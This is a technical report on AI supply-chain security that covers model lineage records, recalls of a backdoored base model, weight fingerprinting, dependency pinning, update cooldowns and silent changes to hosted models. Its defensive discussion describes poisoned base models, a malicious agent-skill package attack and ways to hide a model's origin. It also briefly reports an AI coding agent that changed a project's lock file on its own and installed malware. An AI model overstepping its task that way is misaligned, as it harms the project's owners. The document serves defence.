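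Developers keep poor records of their use of another model's output. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, examined 760,460 models collected in July 2024 and found 1,416 cases in which a developer had listed a model as a training dataset. Some of these developers may have trained on the listed model's output, and others may have filled in the wrong field, but the records don't show which.

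A valid signature does not help here, because the publisher of the embedding model may have fine-tuned a parent model without knowing it was poisoned, then signed the result.

### Recalling a faulty base model

Suppose that researchers find a backdoor in the parent in the example entry, base-encoder. A full recall would go as follows:

1. **Identify the faulty release.** The publisher lists the commit and file hashes of every affected version.
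2. **Find its children.** Someone searches for every model that declares base-encoder as its parent.
3. **Repeat the search.** They look for the children of those models, and continue until no new ones appear.
4. **Find the applications.** Operators search their AIBOMs and code for every model on the list.
5. **Test, replace or switch off each one.** If the company replaces its embedding model, it must also rebuild the vector database.

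Hashes are little use after the first step, because fine-tuning, merging and compression all produce different files. The search then depends on what each developer declared. Four invented descendants show what can go wrong. (A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them.)

| Descendant | Parent that its developer declared | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| The company's embedding model | example-lab/base-encoder | Found |
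| Another team's fine-tuned model | "base-encoder", with no owner | Found only if someone works out which base-encoder this is |
| A merge of the embedding model with an unrelated model | Only the unrelated model | Missed |
| A compressed copy of that merge | The merge | Missed, because the merge is not on the list |

The compressed copy has an accurate record and the search still misses it. One missing link hides everything below it.

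*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% had usable information about the model they were built from. Even among the fifth of models with the most downloads, 54.3% lacked it. The study also counted 99.6% of the models on the site as fine-tuned, so few of them can lack this information because they have no base model. The information that does exist is often unreliable because users copy it from other repositories.

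These gaps compound with each generation. If each link independently has a 25.8% chance of being recorded, a search will find about 26% of a model's children, 7% of its grandchildren (0.258²) and 2% of its great-grandchildren (0.258³). For the most-downloaded fifth, the figures are about 46%, 21% and 10%. Real links are not independent, because careful developers probably tend to build on each other's work, but a search that relies only on declared parents will still miss most distant descendants.

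A recorded link to a base model may still fail to identify it. Stalnaker found 16,477 references that named a base model without its owner. "Roberta-base" usually means Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name. Another 596 models had changed their names, and references to the old names work only as long as Hugging Face redirects them. He could find no matching model for 2,501 references, and 675 models listed themselves as their own parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also describes developers who list a folder on their own computer as the parent.

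A recall needs to trace every parent of a merged model. That paper keeps only one parent for each merge, which is reasonable for its statistics because it avoids counting a merge several times. A recall that did the same would miss every merge in which the faulty model was the parent left out.

The fourth step can fail even with a complete list of models, because a text search of code misses some model names, as Nguyen and colleagues cautioned. An AIBOM made from the running system could fill this gap if the operator keeps it up to date.

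The company can make its task much easier by searching upwards. It only needs to list the ancestors of the few models it runs and look for base-encoder among them. If it records those ancestors when it first adopts a model, while the publisher's page is still online and someone is available to answer questions, the later search will take minutes. Publishers and registries have the harder job of searching downwards through all of base-encoder's descendants to warn everyone else.

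### What automatically generated AIBOMs contain

Hardly any company will write these entries by hand, so the quality of automatic tools matters. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on the Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, producing 97,940 AIBOMs. The generator scores its own output for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and no AIBOM scored above 69.

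| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use; information about training | 0% |

The generator filled in a description for almost every model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text. A check that tested only whether the field was present would have passed nearly all the models.

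The zeros are probably due as much to the generator as to the publishers. It is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 model pages described an intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. Better tools could therefore raise some of these figures without any extra work from publishers. The low figure for datasets is more worrying, because tools cannot extract information that publishers never wrote down.

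The main problem for a recall is that the study's results do not include a field for parent models. An AIBOM could therefore get the study's highest score and still be useless for tracing a faulty ancestor. A company that asks suppliers for AIBOMs should check the ancestors field directly and disregard the overall score.

### Recording lineage during training

The most reliable time to record a parent model is when training starts, because the training program has to load it. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that records it without relying on the developer's honesty. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but cannot run any code on the platform. A worker program trains the model in an isolated container and hashes every input and output. It then writes a CycloneDX AIBOM and signs it with the platform's key, so others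 can later check a file against the record.

Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, so the added time is no great obstacle, at least for small models. The platform also detected every unauthorised change to a file in the researchers' tests.

The restrictions on developers are a greater limitation. The platform supports only certain classification and prediction tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and its creators describe it as a proof of concept. They ban custom code because developers might use it to falsify the record, but almost everyone who trains a large language model uses custom code. The platform also covers only one training run at a time. It cannot yet link a child model's AIBOM to its parent's, which a recall requires.

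The platform also accepts poisoned data if it is in the right format. The AIBOM will then contain an accurate hash of a poisoned dataset. The hash is still useful, because anyone who later discovers the poisoning can use it to find every model that the platform trained on that exact file.

The platform has its own upstream components, including Trivy, which it uses to scan its containers and whose compromise probably led to the LiteLLM attack. Anyone who relies on a neutral observer to record training also has to check what software the observer runs.

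### Working out an undeclared parent

An investigator has to infer the parent of each of the millions of models that already lack a record. The simplest method is to read the model's page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 parent-child pairs after the benchmark's creators had removed the structured field for the base model. A program that listed the model names in the remaining text in order of appearance put the correct parent first in 54% of cases. A more elaborate method, which learned from the network of links between models, did so in 44%. Accuracy would probably be lower for models whose developers never declared a parent, since people who leave the field blank may also write less on the page.

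Weights provide stronger evidence, because a developer who copies a model also copies the numbers in it. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built, modelDNA, works in four steps:

1. It downloads between 100 and 300 MB from fixed positions in the model's files, instead of the full 15 GB or so of a model with seven billion parameters.
2. It summarises these samples as a fingerprint, which includes some of the weights themselves and statistics on how they vary from layer to layer.
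3. It compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models.
4. It converts the similarities into a probability of descent, and reports a match only at 90% or above.

The method was tested on models whose publishers had documented the parent. It chose the correct parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. This is a very good result, but the sample is so small that the true success rate for identifying parents could be as low as about 75%, using a 95% confidence interval.

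Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high because they expect people to use the tool in disputes over copying, where a false accusation is the worst mistake. In a recall, missing a descendant is worse than running an unnecessary test, so an operator should also investigate matches between 50% and 90%, which the tool labels suggestive but inconclusive.

Compressed copies are often easy to recognise. The tool restores the stored numbers to approximately their original values before comparing them. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can do this for GGUF files but cannot yet read some other compressed formats.

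Merges are harder because each has several parents, but simple arithmetic can often recover the mixture. Suppose that a certain weight is 0.500 in model A, 0.510 in model B and 0.504 in the merge. The merge must be 60% A and 40% B, since 0.6 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.510 = 0.504. For several parents and a large sample of weights, the tool looks for the shares α that come closest to satisfying

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

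where y is the sample from the merge and each x is the matching sample from a possible parent. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models whose creator had published the recipe, the tool estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The published shares were 36%, 34% and 30%.

The investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and a wrong list gives misleading shares. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one model's true parent off the list but included its grandparents, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44%. In a recall, that result would still be a useful clue that the model belongs to the affected family.

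These methods miss some descendants. If a developer adds layers to a model, as happened with SOLAR-10.7B, modelDNA can no longer line up the weights and reports no match. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange the weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats most of the comparisons. A model trained only on another's outputs shares no weights with it, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection, though Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment shows that such a connection can matter.

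Other methods compare how models behave. PhyloLM, which Bin Adil and Aamir list as an alternative, builds a family tree from outputs alone, so it works on hosted models. REEF compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. Bin Adil and Aamir rate REEF the most robust of the published methods, but it requires the weights of both models and enough computing power to run them. Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence of descent than similar weights, since two unrelated models may have learned from the same public text.

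An inventory should distinguish inferred parent models from declared ones. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces a version, due in autumn 2026, that records the technique behind each conclusion, the level of confidence and who reached it. An operator could then record "probably descended from base-encoder, 93%, from a comparison of weights" and decide during a recall whether that is enough to act on.

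### Whether inventories speed up a response

Suppliers may produce AIBOMs only because customers ask for them, and nobody may open the files in an emergency. The research so far does not rule this out. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, report that automated AIBOMs reduced manual oversight by 63%, and that 96.2% of their system's matches between vulnerabilities and components were correct. But they measured this in a simulated research environment running a standard cancer-prediction workflow, and did not time a recall. Neither did Erfan and colleagues or Vandendriessche and colleagues, and none of these studies documents a real incident that an AIBOM shortened.

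Experience with packages gives some hope that faulty models can be traced. After the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch could count the exposed packages because Python packages declare their dependencies in machine-readable form. Nobody could produce a comparable list for a faulty model on Hugging Face today. Inventories shorten the search after an attack, but one would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, which was over within an hour. They matter most for faults that stay hidden for a long time, as a backdoor in a base model might.

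Whether inventories identify every system that contains a faulty model depends on what suppliers leave out. In July 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and 17 other organisations issued new minimum requirements for software inventories, which also apply to AI systems. The list of basic fields grew from seven to 17 and now includes component hashes. As TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out, the guidance provides no way to detect a component that a supplier has omitted.

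A company can run a drill as a rough test of its inventory. Someone picks a base model that is an ancestor of something the company uses, declares it faulty, and times how long the engineers take to list every affected application using only the inventory. They then compare the list with the models that the company's servers have actually loaded, to find anything a real recall would have missed.

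## Pinning packages and downloaded models, and waiting before updating

An inventory stays accurate only while the components stay the same. If the document assistant's servers fetch the newest version of every package whenever an engineer rebuilds them, last week's inventory may be wrong, and the company may be running code that nobody there has tested. Pinning each component to one exact version prevents this. Pinning also blocks fixes, so the company must decide when to update. Many developers now wait a few days after each release.

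### From a version range to a hash

Suppose that the assistant uses a package called doc-splitter (an invented name) to cut documents into passages, and that the developers have tested version 1.4.2. They can fix it more or less strictly:

| Rule | What the installer accepts | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version range, such as "1.4 or later" | Any release from 1.4 onwards | doc-splitter and everything it depends on |
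| Exact version, 1.4.2 | Only release 1.4.2 | The packages doc-splitter depends on, and the file behind the version number |
| Lock file without hashes | One recorded version of every package, direct or indirect | The files behind the version numbers |
| Lock file with hashes | Only files identical to the recorded ones | Nothing, until someone rewrites the lock file |

If an attacker publishes a poisoned version 1.4.3, the range allows it at the next installation and the other rules block it. Datadog Security Labs describes a developer who accepts a range as "implicitly trusting future code". If the attacker poisons a package that doc-splitter depends on, pinning doc-splitter to an exact version does not help, because doc-splitter's developers wrote the rule for that package and probably used a range. A lock file does help, because it also pins indirect packages.

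The hash matters when the file changes but the version number does not. For instance, someone might replace the file on a company's internal mirror. PyPI does not let publishers overwrite a file, but they have been able to add another file to an existing version, such as one for a different processor. An installer may then choose the new file over the original.

Software writes these lists, because few people would write them by hand. When Willison used version 26.1 of pip, Python's standard installer, to lock two packages, the resulting file had 519 lines. Pip also has a mode that rejects any package without a recorded hash, including indirect dependencies.

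Even a careful review can fail to prevent an attack if a package is not pinned. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep involving agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads. An author publishes a harmless script that names a package without a version. At the time of review, that package is harmless or does not yet exist, so reviewers have nothing malicious to find. The author later publishes a malicious version, and the script fetches it on its next run, although nothing in the skill has changed. Pinning the package version would have prevented this attack with almost no effort.

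### Tags, branches and abandoned model names

Many components come straight from a repository instead of a package registry. A commit's identifier is a hash computed from the repository's files and history, so it always refers to the same files. A tag is a readable label, such as v1.2, attached to one commit. The repository's owner, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can move a tag to another commit, even though it looks like a fixed version. A branch, such as "main", moves with every new commit.

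Attackers used this against Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise probably led to LiteLLM's. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, they moved many of Trivy's version tags to new commits. Projects that used one of those tags could then run hostile code in their automated builds without any change to their own code.

Hugging Face models sit in repositories of the same kind. A program that gives only a model's name gets the latest commit on the main branch, which the publisher can change at any time. The company can fix its embedding model by adding the commit identifier (shortened here):

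```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/contract-embedder",
    revision="3f9a1c7e…",
)
```

Pinning a model to a commit covers the weights as well as the small files, because the commit includes a hash of each large file. It may not cover all the code. Some models load Python code from a second repository, and the Transformers library fetches the latest version of that code unless the developer pins it separately.

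If an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Renaming carries a similar risk, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name only until someone else takes it. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks re-registered abandoned names and got their own code to run on model-hosting services from Google and Microsoft.

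A commit identifier protects against this because the new owner's repository will not contain the old commit unless it also contains the same files. The download therefore fails instead of delivering a substitute, and the company needs its own copy of the model to keep the assistant running.

### Why pinning only the direct dependencies does little

Most developers who pin by hand pin the packages they chose themselves. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested whether this protects projects that use npm, the JavaScript registry. They took 10,000 popular packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories and made two copies of each project's dependency list, one with the original version rules and one with every direct dependency pinned. They used an npm option to work out what each copy would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

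The main measure was the number of floating dependencies, the links in the dependency graph that accept new releases automatically and so could let in a malicious update. Pinning reduced the average only from 432 to 428. The typical repository had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and a project can pin only the direct ones in its own dependency list.

The effect also depended on the size of the graph. In the fitted statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies (plus one) by

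−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

where n is the number of packages in the graph. For 100 packages this comes to −0.13, or about 12% fewer floating dependencies. For 1,000 packages it is +0.06, or about 6% more. The sign changes at 498 packages, and 26% of the repositories were at least that large.

Pinning can increase the number of packages installed because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. Suppose a project uses two packages, "dates" and "reports", and "reports" needs "dates" 1.4 or later. If the project accepts any 1.x version of "dates", npm installs one recent copy that suits both. If the project pins "dates" 1.2, npm must install that version for the project and a newer one for "reports". The newer copy can still be updated, so pinning doesn't prevent npm from installing a poisoned release of "dates". The old copy may also need packages that later versions dropped,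 and an attacker could compromise any of those too.

The harm in large projects is slight, so the stronger finding is that pinning direct dependencies achieves little. Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. These figures assume that the pins stay unchanged for a year, and a team that updates regularly would do better.

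The study also counts every floating dependency as equally likely to be attacked. If attackers prefer well-known packages that developers install directly, pinning those would help more than the count suggests. He et al. defend their assumption by citing earlier research that found no clear pattern in attackers' choice of targets.

Python matters more for AI, but the npm result only partly carries over to it. Python installers normally allow one version of each package in an environment, so a pin cannot create a second copy. If the document assistant pins the dates package at version 1.2 and another package needs 1.4, the installation fails and a developer must resolve the conflict. He and colleagues therefore expect pinning in such systems to have little benefit but not to backfire, though they tested only npm. In both languages, the main weakness is that if the company pins only its dozen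 direct dependencies, nearly 90 others can still change.

For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file that the whole team shares, which also freezes indirect dependencies. Shared lock files were present in 44% of the repositories. However, a lock file works only for the application at the top of the dependency graph, because people who install a package from npm do not receive the locks its developers use.

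He and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the maintainers of a few well-placed packages pinned and reviewed their dependencies on everyone's behalf. Without this effort, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential npm packages would affect an average of 1.93% of all downloads.

| Packages defended | Reduction if they pin direct dependencies | Reduction if they could pin the whole graph below them |
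|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

The last column would require npm to let packages pass their lock files on to users. The simulation assumes that the chosen maintainers review every update immediately and never miss an attack, so its figures are upper limits. Even so, they are a good argument for changing npm, because with that change the same 100 teams would prevent two and a half times as much damage.

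### When software rewrites the pins

A lock file protects an application only while the file stays unchanged, and people increasingly let software change it. GitHub's Dependabot and its rival Renovate check for new releases and open pull requests (proposed code changes) to adopt them. Some projects merge these pull requests automatically if their tests pass.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published poisoned versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript package for web requests. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found at least 895 public repositories that moved to a poisoned version. Dependabot made the first change five minutes after the release. Among the repositories still available for study, bots had opened 154 pull requests that would install the malware. Projects merged 95 of them, and a bot performed 50 of those merges. Pinning an exact version is not much safer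 than allowing a range if a bot updates the pin within minutes and nobody reviews the change.

Pinning to a commit identifier has the same problem. After the attackers moved Trivy's tags, Renovate detected in a few projects that the tag no longer matched the pinned commit and changed the pin to the malicious commit. GitGuardian recommends preventing Renovate from changing a commit identifier unless the version number also changes. GitGuardian also helped investigate a case during the LiteLLM attack in which an AI coding agent decided to update an experimental project's lock file and so installed the malware.

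### How a waiting period works

A cooldown delays these updates. When someone asks for doc-splitter, the installer gets the list of versions and their upload times from the registry. It skips every version less than, say, seven days old and picks the newest of the rest that fits the project's rules. If the registry removes a malicious release within those seven days, the installer never installs it.

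*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) records that the three main Python installers (pip, uv and Poetry) and the leading JavaScript ones now support waiting before updating. Some tools accept either a period, such as seven days, or a fixed date. A fixed date gives the same result every time, which is useful for repeating an experiment, but a developer who forgets to change it will stop receiving updates.

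The effect of a cooldown also depends on which date the tool counts from. For GitHub actions, which are ready-made build steps, Nesbitt found that Dependabot used the date of the commit behind a tag. An action released yesterday from a commit made 100 days ago would therefore pass a seven-day wait immediately. If a project refers to an action by its tag, an attacker who moves the tag can change the code the project runs without an update, so the cooldown doesn't apply.

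Cooldowns in package managers do not cover model downloads. The company can apply the same rule to its embedding model by noting each new commit and waiting a week before testing it. It should count from the day it first saw the commit, because the commit's author can set the date inside it to anything.

### Evidence from past attacks

*We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) recommends a post in which the software developer William Woodruff coined the term "dependency cooldowns". Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks and found that in eight of them, the malicious release was discovered in less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have outlasted the time to discovery in all but one of the ten. He estimated that a cooldown would cut exposure by 80–90%.

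GitHub relied on a larger list of incidents when it made cooldowns standard. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), since July 2026 Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a routine update, unless a project is configured otherwise. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports this default with a review of 21 incidents but does not say who wrote the review. It is probably daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which has the same number of incidents, the same years and the same examples.

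According to that review, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the 21 attacks, reduced the damage from two more, and not helped with the other eight. Those eight include the SolarWinds compromise, which stayed hidden for about nine months, and the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, which took about five weeks to find. They also include the Log4j flaw, which was introduced by mistake.

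A three-day wait would have worked less well than a seven-day one because, by the review's rough timings, it clearly outlasts only eight of the 11 attacks. It would have been too short for torchtriton, a malicious package that targeted users of the AI library PyTorch and stayed available for about five days. In three of the 11 attacks, the attackers moved existing tags on GitHub actions (Trivy's, tj-actions and reviewdog). Waiting would not have protected projects that referred to those tags directly, so eight is a safer count than 11 for the seven-day wait.

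Both lists consist of famous attacks, so they leave out any that remain hidden, and they favour popular packages, which many people watch. In a 2020 study cited by He and colleagues, malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Waiting a week is probably long enough for someone to discover most attacks on a package like axios, but it may be far too short for an obscure package.

Nobody has yet compared how often projects with and without cooldowns install malware. The best study of actual use, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), examined adoption in 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, before the three-day default, 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown. Most chose seven days, and none had given it up altogether. Adoption was 13.6% for Python packages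 installed with pip, but the differences between package systems could have been due to chance.

Of the 92 projects with a known reason for adopting a cooldown, 83 mentioned security. A warning from an automated checking tool prompted 43 of these 83 to adopt one, which suggests that defaults and warnings may spread the practice faster than persuasion. The developers of one repository misspelt the setting, so their cooldown delayed nothing. Tanaka and colleagues excluded that repository from the sample, but its developers may well have believed they were protected.

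### The cost to urgent repairs

In September 2025, an attacker published poisoned versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed them after about two hours. The same seven-day wait that would have kept them out can also leave a known flaw open for a week:

| Policy | Malicious release removed after two hours | Urgent security fix |
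|---|---|---|
| No wait | Installed if an update runs during those two hours | Available at once |
| Seven days for everything | Not installed | Available after seven days |
| Seven days, with security fixes exempt | Not installed, unless it passes as a security fix | Available once someone publishes a warning about the flaw |

A project that updates once a day at a random time has a one-in-twelve chance of updating during a two-hour attack window. The risk from any one attack is modest, but it recurs with every attack on any of the project's packages.

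Waiting before updating is a bigger drawback for projects that would otherwise update quickly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed security problems. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot, 73.2 days for those using only its security updates, and 10.4 days for those that had set it up to propose every new version. A seven-day wait makes little difference to a project that takes months, but it could add two-thirds to the delay of the quickest group. The projects in that group may also have been more diligent to begin with, so Dependabot may not fully explain their speed.

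An exemption for security fixes removes most of this drawback, and Dependabot has one. But the exemption depends on a published warning, and developers sometimes release a fix before they announce the flaw. During that gap, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. A reader commenting on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) points out that language models have made this much quicker. A company should therefore let its engineers approve individual new versions by hand, particularly for software exposed to the internet.

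Attackers could also exploit the exemption. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) suggests that someone who controls a package could report a vulnerability in its previous version so that users rush to install a malicious new one. This seems possible, but a public warning also draws security researchers to the release, which most attackers would rather avoid.

### If everyone waits

Cooldowns seem to depend on other people installing malware first. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who don't wait become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited a week, an attack might be discovered a week later.

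Woodruff replied that much of the detection comes from security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly and don't need to wait for a victim. He also thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to delay updates. GitHub's figures give his first point some support. Its database added more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day, and victims are unlikely to have reported most of them.

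Scanners do not find everything, though. An engineer discovered the XZ Utils backdoor because a system was running more slowly than expected, which could not have happened if nobody had installed it. insanitybit adds that past attacks were designed for victims who updated quickly. If cooldowns become normal, attackers may write code that stays inactive for a few weeks. Scanners that read code could still recognise some of it, but those that watch for suspicious behaviour would have less to detect. Woodruff's 80–90% is therefore better read as an estimate for past attacks than as a forecast.

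Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting treats every release as equally suspicious and doesn't identify the bad ones. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that inspects releases. But waiting and inspection work well together, since waiting gives inspectors time to find bad releases.

Paterson proposes moving the wait to the registry, which would hold every new release for a few days before offering it to the public. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, and the registry could alert the package's maintainers, who would notice if they had not made it. This would also protect people who have not configured a cooldown. With today's cooldowns, a developer can bypass the company's settings by running one install command outside the project. As with cooldowns, urgent fixes would need a way around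 the wait, and attackers would try to use it.

Woodruff agreed that such queues would be better but thought that developers would be reluctant to give up instant publication. Brockmeier reported that, as of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for one. Until that changes, the company has to set the waiting period itself in every installer that its developers and their AI agents might use.

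## Hosted models: dated versions, retirements and silent changes

A waiting period in every installer doesn't protect the document assistant's language model, because no installer downloads it. The company selects the model by name in each request, and it can pin only that name, not a hash.

### What a model name fixes

A snapshot is a version of a hosted model that the supplier promises to keep unchanged until retirement. An alias is a name that the supplier moves to newer versions. A snapshot's name can look like an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in model names with the 4.6 generation, and promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing snapshot.

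Google divides its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. The new release may be unfinished. In January 2026, for example, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview model. Google recommends a stable name for most production applications, but says only that stable models "usually don't change", a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

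OpenAI lists many of its models under both a plain name and a dated one, such as gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07. The three companies' retirement rules differ more than their names do:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to pin | The dated one | The model ID, with its date if it has one | A specific stable name |
| Notice before retirement | At least six months; three for specialised and image models; possibly two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | At least two weeks for previews; in 2026, 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
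| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a successor |

OpenAI promises the longest notice, six months, but allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. A complaint on the OpenAI community forum describes this as "without required notice". OpenAI's retirement list gives no reason for the shorter period, so a company that relies on the published minimum should also plan for three months' notice.

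On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for two stable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, to newer ones instead of refusing them. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks, and its introductory price was due to last until the end of the year. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though customers may have had one by email.

Google gave notice of the next redirections. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and redirected it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, at the newer model's prices. Six weeks before the announcement, Google had said the 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 15 December, Google will redirect Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. The price per token is the same, but Carbon may use more tokens for reasoning,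 which would make answers slower and more expensive.

Redirection keeps an application running but changes the model behind a name that its developers thought they had pinned. They are more likely to notice a failed request than this change. Old code may also fail after redirection. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejects some settings that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model does not support conversations in which the developer has written the start of its reply.

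Retirement dates can also depend on where the company buys the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers the platforms that Anthropic operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, Google Cloud blocks new users a month before a model's retirement date and makes the model inaccessible after that date, rather than redirecting requests as the Gemini API does.

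Companies that have fine-tuned a hosted model are in a worse position. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned version shuts down with its base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-serve platform, so they cannot simply repeat their training on the successor. Users of hosted embedding models face a milder form of this problem. When Google retired text-embedding-004 in January 2026, users had six weeks to choose another model and recompute every stored vector.

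### What can change behind a fixed name

A supplier that leaves a model's weights unchanged still changes the system around them. A router sends each request to a server, and safety classifiers may examine the text. The server's software computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program chooses one. Anthropic says the router, classifiers and sampling logic can all change while the model's name stays the same, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model begins to behave differently.

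Three such faults overlapped in August and September 2025, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went astray. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.
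- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to tokens that did not belong. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- **A compiler bug.** Also in late August, Anthropic rewrote its sampling code and removed an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

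Pinning a snapshot gave no protection, because the faults were not in the model's weights. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed contradictory.

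In March and April 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no harm, but broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

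The API was unaffected this time, so a company calling the same models directly would have seen no change. The document assistant's developers write their own system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and can keep it under version control. They should also set the reasoning effort explicitly, since the supplier can change the default.

Anthropic wrote both accounts, and outsiders can't check its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. It was still unusually frank about what went wrong, and if other suppliers have published no similar reports, that would be poor evidence that they have had no such faults.

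### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Developers often set a model's temperature to zero, hoping to get the same answer every time. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the program should always choose the most probable one. The same prompt can still produce different text because the probabilities vary slightly between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can determine the order in which they add up the billions of products in a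 model's calculations. Different chips can also round differently.

These differences are usually far too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a small difference can change which one ranks higher. The answer then continues from a different word, and the rest may differ too.

Precision errors can do more damage. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The servers calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The compiler bug of August 2025 appeared only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

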